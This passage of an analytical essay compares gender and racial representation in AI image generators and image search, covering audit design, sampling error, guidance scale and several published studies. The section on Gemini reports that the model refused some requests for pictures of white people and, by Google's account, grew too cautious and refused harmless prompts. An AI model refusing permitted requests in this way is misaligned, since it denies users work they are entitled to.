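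Papers should justify the proportion they treat as unskewed, but failing to do so doesn't make their measurements wrong. If an auditor reports that women made up 20% of the people in a generator's images, readers who prefer another reference can calculate the skew themselves. An unjustified reference does more harm when a paper publishes only a combined score, such as the average distance from 50%, because readers can't recover the original shares.

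Smith and colleagues also distinguish target fairness from threshold fairness. A study with target fairness names an ideal and measures the distance to it. Threshold fairness adds a rule for how large a distance is acceptable. They cite Naik and Nushi's finding that generated images of only 8 of 43 occupations came within five percentage points of the US workforce. They classify this study inconsistently, listing it under target fairness in one place and as an example of threshold fairness in another.

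A threshold makes claims easier to test, but it needs enough pictures. Suppose the invented job has a target of 30% women and a tolerance of five percentage points. A generator that shows 20 women in 100 pictures falls outside the target range of 25% to 35%, but its long-run share could plausibly be from about 13% to 29%, so an auditor can't rule out a pass. If it showed 200 women in 1,000 pictures, the auditor could. Someone still has to justify both the 30% target and the five-point tolerance.

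### An audit that leaves the target open

Mucher and colleagues tried to design an audit that a US public school or other public institution could use without prescribing a racial mix. They start from a 2023 US Supreme Court ruling that called racial balancing (adjusting a group's numbers to mirror the surrounding population) "patently unconstitutional". They also warn that a public body that required AI companies to meet demographic targets might be forcing those companies to express a message, which constitutional free speech protections restrict.

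Their solution is to measure and disclose without setting a quota. They argue that courts object to sorting people by race to hand out benefits or burdens, but have long accepted racial data in investigations of discrimination. They borrow three proxies from such cases, details that correlate with race without mentioning it: occupation, surname and place of residence. Employers have discriminated against applicants with "ethnic" names, for instance, and lenders have refused mortgages in particular neighbourhoods.

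Mucher and colleagues chose 50 occupations, 50 surnames and 50 places, and made 100 pictures for each with Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell. The prompts asked for something like an identity photo, with one person facing the camera against a plain background. The researchers compared the share of each perceived race in the pictures with US census data.

They summarise the gap as a total variation distance:

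distance = ½ × sum over all groups of |share in the pictures − share in the census|

With two groups, this measure is the absolute value of the skew. For the invented job, it is ½ × (|0.20 − 0.30| + |0.80 − 0.70|) = 0.10. With more groups, it is the smallest fraction of pictures that would have to show someone from a different group for the set to match the census.

The average distance was 0.310 for Flux Schnell, 0.312 for Imagen 4 Fast and 0.452 for Stable Diffusion. So nearly a third of the pictures from the two closest models would have to change. But for the surnames Schmidt, Chen and Kim, all three models had distances below 0.1. These averages don't describe ordinary use, because Mucher and colleagues deliberately chose occupations, names and places in which particular racial groups are common.

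A single distance also doesn't show whether a group is overrepresented or underrepresented. Stable Diffusion showed too few white people by US standards, while the other two models showed too many. All three tended to show too few Black people. Imagen 4 Fast fell short of the census share of Black people on every prompt for which that share was above 5%.

The ranking changes if the standard is variety. Stable Diffusion was furthest from the census, but it produced the widest range of skin tones and the darkest skin on average. An institution that wanted pupils to see a range of people might prefer Stable Diffusion.

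Mucher and colleagues leave that choice to the institution, and they admit that their distance measure assumes a desired distribution. Admitting this makes the value judgement visible but doesn't remove the legal problem. If a school district uses the audit to reject any generator that falls short of a chosen racial mix, it comes close to setting the kind of target the audit was meant to avoid. Mucher and colleagues say only that audits for purchasing decisions are "arguably" permissible.

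The opening example from Mucher and colleagues also shows the limits of matching the census. A schoolgirl asks for a picture of a lawyer six times, gets a white man each time and concludes that lawyers don't look like her. About 5% of US lawyers are Black. If the girl is Black and the generator matches that figure exactly, there is still about a 74% chance (0.95⁶) that none of her six pictures shows a Black lawyer. Mucher and colleagues leave open whether a generator should reflect the current profession or a more equal future one.

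### Gemini's historical pictures

In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot generated pictures of people of colour in German uniforms from the Second World War and showed America's Founding Fathers as Black. It also refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people about three weeks after launching the feature. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias", as Michigan Public (2024) reported.

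Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that the company had tuned the product to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. Someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. But he said the tuning didn't account for requests where a range was clearly wrong, and that over time the model also became too cautious and refused harmless prompts.

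*Adobe Firefly repeats the same AI blunders as Google Gemini* (Albergotti, 2024) reported in March 2024 that Adobe's Firefly, given prompts similar to those tried on Gemini, produced pictures of Black Vikings and of Black soldiers fighting for Nazi Germany. Adobe replied that it tests Firefly's pictures to avoid harmful stereotypes and to make sure they "match the reality of the world we live in". Those two aims can conflict for a prompt such as "construction worker", because nearly all construction workers in the United States are men.

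The episode is hard to resolve with any single rule. An equal split is wrong for images of German soldiers in 1943, and so are proportions from today's labour statistics, because the relevant facts are those of 1943. A rule of historical and statistical accuracy works for the soldiers but gives no guidance for most images of people walking dogs. If a user asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", one of Raghavan's examples, the prompt specifies the person's race, and no reference distribution should override it.

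A sensible system would identify the kind of request before applying any proportion. If the prompt names a group, the system would show that group. If the prompt refers to a particular time, place or event, the system would follow the factual record. The dispute between parity and labour statistics concerns the remaining requests, such as "a chief executive".

Gemini's failure is weak evidence against diversity in ordinary occupation pictures, because a picture of a wartime soldier can be historically false in a way that a picture of an unnamed female executive can't. Richter and colleagues cite the failure as a warning to companies that disregard users' expectations, though they acknowledge this difference elsewhere in the paper.

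### Which country's workforce?

Most of the audits use US labour statistics, although the products have users in many countries. Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala (2025), in *The Digital Mirror*, instead sorted jobs by women's share of the Finnish workforce. They argue that their results generalise internationally because Finland's list of occupations follows a classification that most countries use. A shared classification makes job titles comparable, but the share of women in each job can still differ between countries.

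Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, surveyed 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria about who usually does various jobs and household tasks. Americans strongly associated secretaries with women, while Indians associated them with men. Americans also strongly associated hairdressing with women, while Indian answers were close to neutral. A generator that showed every secretary as a woman would match American expectations and contradict Indian ones.

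The obvious remedy is to use each country's official figures, but good figures don't always exist. Kazemi and colleagues found no comparable occupational statistics for Kenya or Nigeria. In India, their survey closely matched official data for five formal jobs, such as doctor and teacher (a correlation of 0.89), but the correlation across all 12 jobs was only 0.42. The researchers attribute the lower correlation to official surveys that miss many women in informal work. If women made up 30% of a job's workers but official figures recorded 20%, a generator that showed 20% would appear unskewed.

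A worldwide average can also hide skew within individual countries. Suppose women hold 30% of the invented job in one country and 12% in another country with an equally large workforce. The average is 21%, so a generator that shows 20% women has a skew of only −1 point. Yet its share of women is ten points too low for the first country and eight points too high for the second.

The choice of reference population can reverse a judgement about a model's racial skew. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo was the furthest from the US census partly because it showed so many Asian people. Mucher and colleagues point out that Asians would make up a much larger share of a global reference, so the same pictures might be closer to the world's population than to the US population.

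Some skews are too large for the choice of country to matter much. Leppälampi and colleagues chose jobs spread roughly evenly from almost entirely female to almost entirely male. In spring 2024, DALL·E 3 showed women in only 39 of 311 usable pictures, or about 13%, while Ideogram 1.0 showed them in 153 of 291, or 53%. Women are unlikely to hold only 13% of the jobs on such a varied list in any country. But using another country's figures could easily cancel or reverse a skew of five percentage points.

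A company could also adjust the pictures to each user's location. A reply marked as the correct answer in itsf999's (2025) support thread, *Alle Fotos mit Personen enthalten zumeist farbige Menschen* ("All photos with people mostly contain people of colour"), states that Adobe Firefly does this for ethnicity. The customer, who lived in Europe, answered that the results didn't fit that explanation. One complaint can't show how well the feature works, but location is a doubtful guide even if it works well, because a designer in Berlin may be making a brochure for a hospital in Nairobi.

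## A fixed page of results and a series of random draws

Whichever reference distribution an auditor picks, the share they measure in the pictures is a full count for a search page but an estimate for a generator. If 42 of the 100 people on a search page are women, women's share of that page is exactly 42%, apart from labelling mistakes, because the auditor has counted everyone on it. If 42 of 100 generated engineers are women, 42% is only an estimate of the share the generator would settle on after a great many pictures.

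An auditor of a generative model can also replace unusable pictures by generating more. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* aimed for 1,000 faces per model and condition, and replaced every picture in which its software found no face. Prompts for fearful people required the most replacements, because several models often drew people with both hands over their faces. The resulting percentages therefore describe only pictures with a detectable face. On a search page, an auditor can replace unusable pictures only by going further down the ranking.

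### What can change between two audits

A search page depends on the date, the place and the user. Ulloa and colleagues allowed for this by searching from three locations, with two browsers and in two waves. Feng and Shah, in *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?*, used a private browser window and saved up to 200 pictures per search. A private window keeps the researcher's search history out of the results, but a logged-in user may see a different page.

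In a generative model, the seed changes the individual picture, while the settings and the model version change the share of men and women across pictures. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, asked Stable Diffusion 2.1, a 2022 model, for "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied only the number of denoising steps, leaving the trained network unchanged. As the number of steps increased, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7% and the share of women fell from 5.1% to 1.3%. Each figure is based on at least 673 pictures, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A score for image quality levelled off while the share of men was still rising, so image quality doesn't determine one correct number of steps.

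Newer models also differ widely from each other. *EmergencyBias* (2026) tested seven generators on emergency scenes. Overall bias scores ranged from 17.55 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image to 37.12 for Qwen-Image-2512, and gender varied more between models than any other trait. A company can also change a hosted model between two visits. Weinmann and colleagues collected their pictures in two rounds four weeks apart, partly to avoid catching a brief fluctuation.

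### How far a sample can miss

The typical error of an estimated share depends on the true share p and the number of pictures n:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a generator whose true share of women is 50%, this gives the following results, assuming that each picture is an independent draw:

| Pictures | 95% margin of error | Chance of missing by more than 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±14 points | 48% |
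| 100 | ±10 points | 27% |
| 500 | ±4 points | 2% |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | 0.1% |

The test that Naik and Nushi applied to 50 pictures per job, which requires a result within five points of the workforce, is therefore demanding. A generator that matched the workforce perfectly would fail it almost half the time for an evenly split job and 23% of the time for a job with a true share of 10%. Across a varied list of jobs, it might pass on between half and three-quarters of them, so a real generator's score should be compared with that range rather than with 100%.

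Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, build this uncertainty into the verdict. They put an interval around the measured gap between the pictures and the reference, and they call the fairness criterion supported if the whole interval lies within the tolerance, violated if the whole interval lies outside it, and inconclusive otherwise. For K settings of the generator and N pictures at each, their 95% margin is:

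margin = √(ln(2K / 0.05) / (2N))

With one setting and 50 pictures, the margin is 19 points, so even a sample that matched the reference exactly could not show that the generator is within five points of it. With five settings, an auditor would need about 1,060 pictures at each to reach a five-point margin. The formula is conservative by design, and a more exact one would require fewer pictures, but 50 would still be far too few.

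A count of zero requires a separate calculation. Stable Diffusion XL drew no women in 64 pictures of "a competent person". If its true share of women is s, the chance of drawing none in 64 pictures is (1 − s)⁶⁴, which is 5% when s is about 4.6%. The one-sided 95% upper limit is therefore about 4.6%, so the generator might still draw a woman as often as once in 22 pictures. By contrast, if a search page shows 64 people and no women, the share of women on that page is zero.

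### Pictures or prompts

These calculations treat the picture as the sampled unit, which is right for a claim about one prompt, one model and one group of settings. For a claim about jobs in general, the unit should be the job. An audit with 100 pictures for each of 45 jobs then has a sample size of 45, and adding more pictures of the same jobs can't correct for an unrepresentative list. Search audits have the same limit, because the auditor can count every result on a page but the pages still come from a limited set of queries.

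*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a study of image generators that isn't about bias, shows how to do this. It draws a new list of prompts from the original list, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. For the main test, it does so 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

The choice of unit matters for the audit by Mucher and colleagues, who report an average distance from the census of 0.310 for Flux Schnell, with a 95% interval from 0.309 to 0.320. They also report a standard deviation of 0.174, which is probably the spread between prompts. If so, treating the 150 prompts as the sample would give a wider interval, from about 0.28 to 0.34. The published interval appears to cover only the randomness of the pictures, so it supports conclusions about those 150 prompts but not about occupations, surnames and places in general.

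Rahman and colleagues use the same starting noise at every setting, so differences between settings can't come from the noise. Gupta and Brown reused 20 seeds across all their jobs, which helps comparisons between jobs in the same way. But if a few of those seeds happen to produce more men, they may do so for many jobs at once, and the average over all the jobs is then less certain than it would be if every picture had its own seed.

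Some benchmarks use very few seeds. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) recommends at least three, because bias scores from two single seeds correlate at only 0.62, while the average of three seeds has a reliability of 0.83. Three may be enough to compare averages over many prompts, but it is far too few to estimate the share of women for one job, since three pictures of one person each can only give 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

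### Four men in a row

In Naik and Nushi's study, 70% of DALL-E 2's pictures of a "person" showed men. At that rate, a user who asks for four pictures has a 24% chance (0.7⁴) of getting only men. Everyone who looks through a search page with 70 men and 30 women sees both groups.

The first four people on the search page could also all be men. If the order were random, the probability would be about 23%, almost the same as for the generator. But everyone who got that page would see the same four men and could scroll down to the women. Each user of the generator gets a separate random draw, and a user who gets four men has no larger page to scroll through.

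Even a generator that depicts women half the time would show only one gender in one out of eight sets of four images. A product could prevent this by making two men and two women each time. An audit that pooled all the images would give both designs the same score, even though only the first would ever show a user four images of the same gender.

Representational skew is a property of a set of images, since a single picture of one engineer has no gender ratio. Singh and Joachims (2018) explain in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* why a search page is a natural set to judge. People sometimes treat the results as a "statistical sample", expecting, for instance, a search for "CEO" to show roughly the right number of women. A user who generates one picture for a slide probably has no such expectation. But someone who sees such slides from hundreds of people is seeing a sample of the generator's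 output, whether or not they know it.

According to *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021), a single ranking is unlikely to give everyone a fair share of attention, so researchers have proposed amortized fairness, which spreads attention fairly over many rankings. Singh and Joachims similarly let a system choose between several rankings at random, so that the result is fair on average. An image generator already draws its outputs at random, so it would be fair in this sense, without any added mechanism, if each group appeared in the right share of its images over the long run.

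This reasoning transfers poorly to image generators, though. A job applicant who appears near the bottom of a website's list today may appear at the top tomorrow and regain some of the attention she lost. Generated people can't benefit from attention, so the people affected are the viewers. A girl who has seen six white male lawyers gains nothing when a stranger's request produces an image of a Black woman lawyer.

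The right set therefore depends on the harm in question. For the total stock of pictures in circulation, the long-run share is what counts. For what one viewer learns, the chance of a one-sided run matters too. With a share p of men and k independent pictures, that chance is:

chance of seeing only one gender = pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ

Auditors can calculate this from the share they already report, and it would be worth publishing alongside the skew. Portrayal is different, because a sexualised caricature of a construction worker is demeaning regardless of what the other pictures show.

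### The order of a page

A plain count also ignores where people appear on a search page. *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?* (2021) counts the pictures of men and of women among the first K results, leaving out those that show both. Its bias score is like the one Lyu and colleagues calculated for generators, but is positive when men are in the majority and negative when women are. If five pictures of men come before five of women, the bias is 0 for the first ten pictures and 1, the maximum, for the first five.

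Rank-weighted measures give earlier positions more weight. Singh and Joachims use a common formula in which the person at position j gets an exposure of 1 / log(1 + j). In their example, an employer sees three male applicants above three female ones, although the groups' average relevance differs by only 0.03. The formula gives the men 64% of the exposure. Singh and Joachims say the women get "30% less", which is roughly the gap in percentage points. Relative to the men, the women get 45% less.

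The same weights can change the skew of an image page. Suppose that women are four of the first ten people shown and 40% of the workforce, so the unweighted skew is zero. If the women are in the last four positions, they get only 27% of the exposure, a skew of −13 points. If they are in the first four, they get 56%.

Measures of this kind differ in what they compare the ranking with. *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs* (Yang and Stoyanovich, 2016) compares a group's share of the top 10, the top 20 and so on with its share of the whole list, giving less weight to the later comparisons. Because this measures only order, a page with 10% women spread evenly from top to bottom would get a perfect score, even for a job in which most workers are women. Pew Research Center's comparison of the first woman's position with the first man's reflects both order and the number of each on the page, since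 the first member of a smaller group tends to appear later.

Feng and Shah compare the pictures with the workforce instead. They use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. They calculate it between the workforce and the first picture, then the first two, then the first three, and so on, and average the results. Early pictures count for more because they enter more of the comparisons. But the first picture usually shows only one gender, which makes the divergence as they write it infinite, so the formula needs an adjustment for zeros.

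The weights also depend on an assumption about where people look, as *Assessing Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results Using Ranking Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out. Image results usually appear in a grid, and a formula designed for a list of links may not match where people look in a grid.

Image generation has no direct equivalent of search rank. If the seeds are random, a woman is as likely to appear in the first picture as in the fourth, so the order carries no information. Ranking applies only if a system makes more pictures than it shows. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* tests such a system, in which a second model picks one picture out of 16. If that model tended to pick male engineers, it could add its own skew, and an auditor who saw only the chosen pictures could not separate that skew from the generator's.

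### The same face again

Ten Black engineers in 100 pictures may look like ten different people or like the same man ten times. To measure this, Mucher and colleagues had a program turn each face into a list of numbers. They compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and lower when they differ. Their homogeneity gap for a group is:

gap = average similarity within the group − average similarity to other groups

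Pictures that the software classified as Black were the most alike in all three generators. The gap for these faces was 0.110 in Flux Schnell, although that model produced the most varied faces overall. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, faces classified as white were also fairly uniform, with a gap of 0.107, compared with 0.065 for faces classified as Asian. That model's faces were the least varied of the three overall, even though it had produced the widest range of skin tones.

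The largest difference is also the least certain. In Imagen 4 Fast, the average similarity between faces was 0.405 for the darkest skin tones and 0.183 for the next band, but the generator made only 40 pictures in the darkest band. The 780 pairs compared in that band all come from those 40 pictures, and perhaps from only a few prompts, so they are weaker evidence than 780 independent pairs would be. The face program may also be worse at telling dark-skinned people apart, which would raise the score even if the faces were no more alike. Running the same measurement on photographs of real people would help test this.

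### What guidance strength does to variety

Raising the guidance scale usually reduces variety. At each step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and the program exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = empty-prompt prediction + w × (prompt prediction − empty-prompt prediction)

At w = 1 this is just the prediction for the prompt. In an idealised case, where all pictures of women fit the prompt equally well and so do all pictures of men, the odds of a woman change as follows:

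odds at scale w = empty-prompt odds × (odds at scale 1 / empty-prompt odds)ʷ

Guidance pushes pictures away from what the empty prompt produces, so raising the guidance scale can make an evenly split job mostly male. Suppose the empty prompt produces 60% women and a job prompt produces 50% at scale 1. At scale 4, the job prompt would produce about 23% women.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found something similar in real models in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*. They tested a version of FLUX.2 on 33 jobs at five guidance scales from 1 to 5, where 4 is the default. Across the five scales, the highest and lowest shares of women for a job differed by 15.9 percentage points on average. Some of that is sampling error, because five estimates would differ even if the scale had no effect. But the difference shrank to 8.4 points when they corrected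 the guidance, so sampling error probably explains no more than about half of the 15.9 points.

Kim and colleagues also compared low and high guidance scales for 25 jobs and four templates. In FLUX.2, stronger guidance increased the majority gender's share in 96% of the combinations for jobs held mostly by men, but in only 40% of those for jobs held mostly by women. Guidance tended to add men when the share of women was below 63%. They attribute this to an empty prompt that leans towards women. When they shifted the empty prompt towards men, the threshold moved to 50% and the imbalance shrank, which is good evidence for their explanation.

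Roos and colleagues saw the same general pattern in small models trained on data with known proportions. Weak guidance could make the pictures less skewed than the training data, and strong guidance made them more skewed. They suggest that strong guidance pulls pictures towards the average member of a category.

A model adjusted to reduce bias can still produce different results at different guidance scales. Kim and colleagues tested a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that its developers had retrained for fairness, and the share of women in its images varied by 19.3 percentage points across five scales. Auditors should report results at several scales and state the formula they used, because papers define the scale differently. Roos and colleagues count it from zero, while Kim and colleagues count from one, so a scale of 3 in the first paper is 4 in the second.

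## Generators and Google Images measured side by side

Prompt wording, seeds and guidance scale can all change a generator's bias figures, which makes it hard to compare even two generators with each other. Three studies compared generators with Google Images, and all three concluded that the generators were more biased. The studies tested DALL·E 2, early versions of Stable Diffusion and an early Midjourney, so their results are out of date, but they are still the main evidence for the claim that generators are more biased than search.

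### Few close matches and a high correlation

Naik and Nushi compared 50 pictures per job from each generator with 2022 labour statistics and with Google Images figures for each job, which they took from the 2020 audit by Metaxa's team rather than from new searches. DALL·E 2 produced almost no women as chief executives or computer programmers, while nearly all of Stable Diffusion's nurses and housekeepers were women. They called the generators a step back from image search.

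Women's share of the pictures was within five percentage points of their share of the workforce for only 8 of 43 jobs in DALL·E 2 and 7 in Stable Diffusion. Yet the correlation between the two shares across jobs was 0.84 for DALL·E 2 and 0.87 for Stable Diffusion. A correlation of 1 would mean that the jobs lie exactly on a rising straight line when the two shares are plotted against each other.

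The share of women in a generator's images can correlate strongly with their share of the workforce and still be wrong for most jobs, because correlation doesn't measure how steep the line is or where it starts. Suppose women make up 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the workers in five jobs, and 0%, 5%, 50%, 95% and 100% of the people in a generator's images of those jobs. The correlation is 0.96, but only the middle job is within five points of the workforce figure.

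A correlation of 0.84 also leaves room for large misses without any exaggeration. Suppose the generator's shares scatter evenly around the true ones, and the true ones have a standard deviation of 30 points, which is plausible for a list that runs from roofers to childcare workers. Then:

typical miss = 30 × √(1 / 0.84² − 1) ≈ 19 points

With errors of that size, about nine of the 43 jobs would fall within five points, so the actual count of eight is roughly what the correlation implies. DALL·E 2's images reflected which jobs are done mostly by women, but usually did not match the percentage of women in each job.

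Naik and Nushi give neither statistic for Google. They compare the generators with search in a chart of individual jobs, but the chart doesn't show how many of Google's results would have passed the five-point test.

The racial makeup of the images followed the workforce much less closely. The correlation for the share of Black people was 0.30 in DALL·E 2 and 0.51 in Stable Diffusion. DALL·E 2 showed no Black people in 72% of the jobs, and Stable Diffusion showed none in 37%. Chance can't explain most of these absences. If 12% of a job's workers are Black and a generator matched the workforce, only about one in 600 sets of 50 pictures would show no Black people.

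Naik and Nushi also used search results to judge the quality of generated pictures. They collected results for queries such as "male doctor" and "female doctor" and compared them with the generated pictures using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much two sets of pictures differ in the visual features that a neural network extracts. DALL·E 2's pictures were usually closer to the search results for the gender that dominated the job, such as male roofers and female nurses.

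They interpret this as lower quality for the other gender, but the distance also rises when a set of pictures lacks variety. For example, DALL·E 2's female announcers were mostly East Asian and had a distance of 237, compared with 164 for male announcers. Adding "female" to the prompt had fixed the shortage of women but created a racial skew.

### Opposite skews and lowered heads

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2023, *Smiling Women Pitching Down*) compared 15,300 DALL·E 2 images, 100 for each of 153 jobs, with 2021 census data and Google Images. DALL·E 2 showed too few women in fields dominated by men and too many in fields dominated by women. The search audits had found only weak evidence of this pattern, called stereotype exaggeration.

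Sun and colleagues also measured smiles and head pitch, meaning whether a face points up or down. Women were more likely than men to smile and to have their heads lowered, especially in jobs held mostly by women. The skew in the numbers of women and men and the differences in how they were portrayed were both stronger in DALL·E 2 than in Google Images.

That last comparison is useful because it measures generated pictures and search results the same way. In either set, a gap in smiling between women and men could reflect their jobs, since a receptionist is more likely to smile for a picture than a crane operator, and receptionists are more often women. If DALL·E 2 puts even more women than Google does into jobs where people tend to smile, its overall gap will be larger for that reason alone, so the gaps within individual jobs are better evidence of a difference in portrayal.

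### A thousand jobs, ten search results each

In *Bias in Generative AI*, Zhou, Abhishek and colleagues (2024) used by far the longest list of occupations, all 1,016 in O\*NET, a US database of jobs and their requirements. They entered "A portrait of" followed by each job title into three image generators and Google. For each job, they made four pictures with Midjourney and two each with DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion, and saved Google's first ten results. They then used software to label every face.

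| Source | Women | Black people |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 23% | 9% |
| Stable Diffusion (Realistic Vision) | 35% | 5% |
| DALL·E 2 | 42% | 2% |
| Google, first ten results | 44.5% | 5.4% |
| US workforce | 46.8% | 12.6% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that all three generators amplified gender and racial disparities relative to both Google and the workforce, but their table of results doesn't support this for race. Midjourney showed a larger share of Black people than Google did, and Stable Diffusion's share did not differ significantly from Google's. Only DALL·E 2 showed a clearly smaller share than Google.

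For gender, the order is the same whichever benchmark the reader picks, but the two comparisons are not equally sound.

### An average over jobs is not a share of workers

The 46.8% in the last row is women's share of everyone employed in the United States, so a job with a million workers affects it a thousand times as much as a job with a thousand. The generators' figures are averages that count every job equally, so they can differ widely from 46.8% even if a generator matches women's real share of each job.

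Take an economy with only two jobs:

| Job | Workers | Women among the workers | Women in the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 900 | 90% | 90% |
| Roofer | 100 | 10% | 10% |

Women make up 820 of the 1,000 workers, or 82%. The generator matches women's share of each job exactly, but the average of its two shares is 50%. An auditor who compared 50% with 82% would report a skew of −32 percentage points where none exists.

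The correct benchmark is the average of women's workforce shares across the same jobs, with each job counted once. For the O\*NET list, this average is probably below 46.8%. Zhou and colleagues report women's workforce share for five groups of jobs, sorted by how much preparation they require. The share is between 38% and 43% in four groups and 59% in the fifth, whose jobs usually need a master's degree or more. If these figures are averages over jobs, the overall average could reach 46.8% only if about a quarter or more of the jobs were in the fifth group, which seems high. DALL·E 2's 42% may therefore be very close to the correct benchmark.

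The same breakdown undermines another of their findings, that the shortage of women shrinks as jobs require more preparation. They suggest that jobs with low requirements carry stronger historical stereotypes. But women's actual share of the workforce also rises towards the top group, so a generator that followed the workforce would show the same trend.

Google's 44.5% is also an average over the 1,016 jobs, so the comparison with Google doesn't have the weighting problem. It is the better of the two comparisons, though it has other weaknesses.

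### Did the generators do worse than search?

The labelling software could account for some of the gap. Zhou and colleagues used Face++, which recognised 98% of the men but 77% of the women when Lyu's team tested it on generated pictures. If those error rates applied here, the true shares of women would be about 28% for Midjourney, 44% for Stable Diffusion and 53% for DALL·E 2. Google's results are mostly photographs, on which Face++ may make fewer mistakes. If so, DALL·E 2 could have shown more women than Google. These corrections are rough because the two studies used different models, but they are far larger than the 2.5-point difference between DALL·E 2 and Google.

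The same words can affect a generator and a search engine differently. "A portrait of dishwashers" specifies the kind of picture a generator should make. Google matches the phrase against captions and web pages, and may return paintings or pages about portrait photography. Few people would type it as a search. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, asking for a portrait lowered women's average share by 17 points compared with asking for a face. A different template might therefore have closed much of the gap for the generators without changing Google's results in the same way. Naik and Nushi's comparison has a related problem, because they used "a portrait of" for DALL·E 2, while Google's figures came from searches that other researchers had designed.

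The plural job titles also matter because they can produce pictures of mixed groups. Zhou and colleagues calculated the share of women in each picture and then averaged those shares. The software found only men in 52% of Midjourney's pictures, so for women to average 23% overall, they must have averaged about 48% in the rest. Many of those pictures therefore probably showed mixed groups, which Kay and colleagues had left out of their search audit.

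"Stable Diffusion" is also a misleading name for the second generator in the table, which was Realistic Vision, a version of Stable Diffusion trained further to make realistic pictures. The software classified more than half of Realistic Vision's faces as Asian, a result Zhou and colleagues partly attribute to that model's training data. These results may not hold for the original Stable Diffusion.

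The number of pictures per job has less effect on the overall average, because errors for individual jobs largely cancel out across 1,016 jobs. It strongly affects rankings of jobs, because with two pictures per job an evenly balanced generator will show only men a quarter of the time. Zhou and colleagues nonetheless rank jobs by the size of their skew. They note that food preparation and serving workers were among the three worst jobs for women in every generator. This agreement across generators is more informative than any single ranking.

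Differences in timing affect Naik and Nushi's comparison most. They compared generators from 2022 with Google results from 2020, and Google's results can change a good deal in two years. The labour statistics also come from different years, but this matters little because the workforce changes more slowly.

Midjourney's gap of about 21 points is too large for labelling errors to explain, so it is good evidence that this early model showed fewer women than Google did, at least in portraits. DALL·E 2's average share of women was about the same as Google's, but Sun and colleagues found that it exaggerated in both directions, which an average over many jobs doesn't show. The evidence that DALL·E 2 did worse than search is therefore much stronger for individual jobs than for its overall share of women.

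### The same jobs, two very different generators

Audits of later models make it hard to treat generators as one group. In spring 2024, Leppälampi and colleagues prompted DALL·E 3 and Ideogram 1.0 with 85 job titles and sorted the jobs by women's share of the Finnish workforce. The table shows women's share of the generated pictures.

| Women in the Finnish workforce | Ideogram 1.0 | DALL·E 3 |
|---|---|---|
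| Over 90% | 98% | 47% |
| 60% to 90% | 65% | 9% |
| 40% to 60% | 48% | 3% |
| 10% to 40% | 35% | 0% |
| Under 10% | 8% | 2% |

Ideogram's share of women falls within the workforce range in every row. For the evenly balanced jobs, its 48% is at least as close to the workforce share as the 42% to 43.5% that the search audits estimated for Google, although a sample of 64 pictures is too small to distinguish those figures. DALL·E 3 systematically under-represents women, who are a minority in its pictures even for jobs that are more than 90% female.

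The rows are averages over 15 to 20 jobs, however, so Ideogram could match closely on average and still show only men or only women for some jobs. Ideogram also made four pictures from each request, while DALL·E 3 needed a separate request for each picture. Leppälampi and colleagues suggest that this may explain the difference. A product that makes four pictures together can vary them on purpose. They didn't test this explanation.

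They also asked for images of students and professors in 11 fields. DALL·E 3 produced 42 men and one woman for each role. Women made up 55% of Ideogram's students but only 30% of its professors.

Women smiled more often than men in both generators' pictures, at 74% versus 33% in Ideogram and 67% versus 28% in DALL·E 3. The jobs shown explain some of this gap. When Leppälampi and colleagues looked only at jobs held mostly by women, men smiled more often, but the gap was still 82% versus 50% in Ideogram and 72% versus 40% in DALL·E 3, about four fifths of its original size in both. This supports Sun and colleagues' interpretation of smiles in DALL·E 2, though the comparison includes only 26 men from Ideogram and 36 women from DALL·E 3.

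Signs of age also differed between men and women. In Ideogram's pictures, 45% of the men and 19% of the women had wrinkles or grey hair. Only one of the 39 women in DALL·E 3's pictures had either.

### DALL·E 3 with the opposite result

A year later, *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) tested five generators on five jobs with neutral prompts such as "A CEO in an office", making ten pictures for each combination. The table gives the share of women.

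| Generator | CEO | Nurse | Software engineer | Teacher | Athlete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 70% | 30% | 60% | 70% | 90% |
| Imagen 4.0 | 50% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 40% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 56% | 100% | 0% | 90% | 40% |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Grok-2 Image | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Stable Diffusion XL Turbo and Grok-2 followed gender stereotypes almost completely, yet each averaged 40% women across the five jobs, only ten points from an equal split. DALL·E 3 reversed the stereotype, showing more women among chief executives than among nurses. Ten pictures are too few to be sure of a model's result for any one job, since seven women in ten is compatible with a long-run share of about 35% to 93%. But over all five jobs, DALL·E 3 produced about 64% women, compared with 13% in the audit by Leppälampi and colleagues, and chance can't account for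 that difference.

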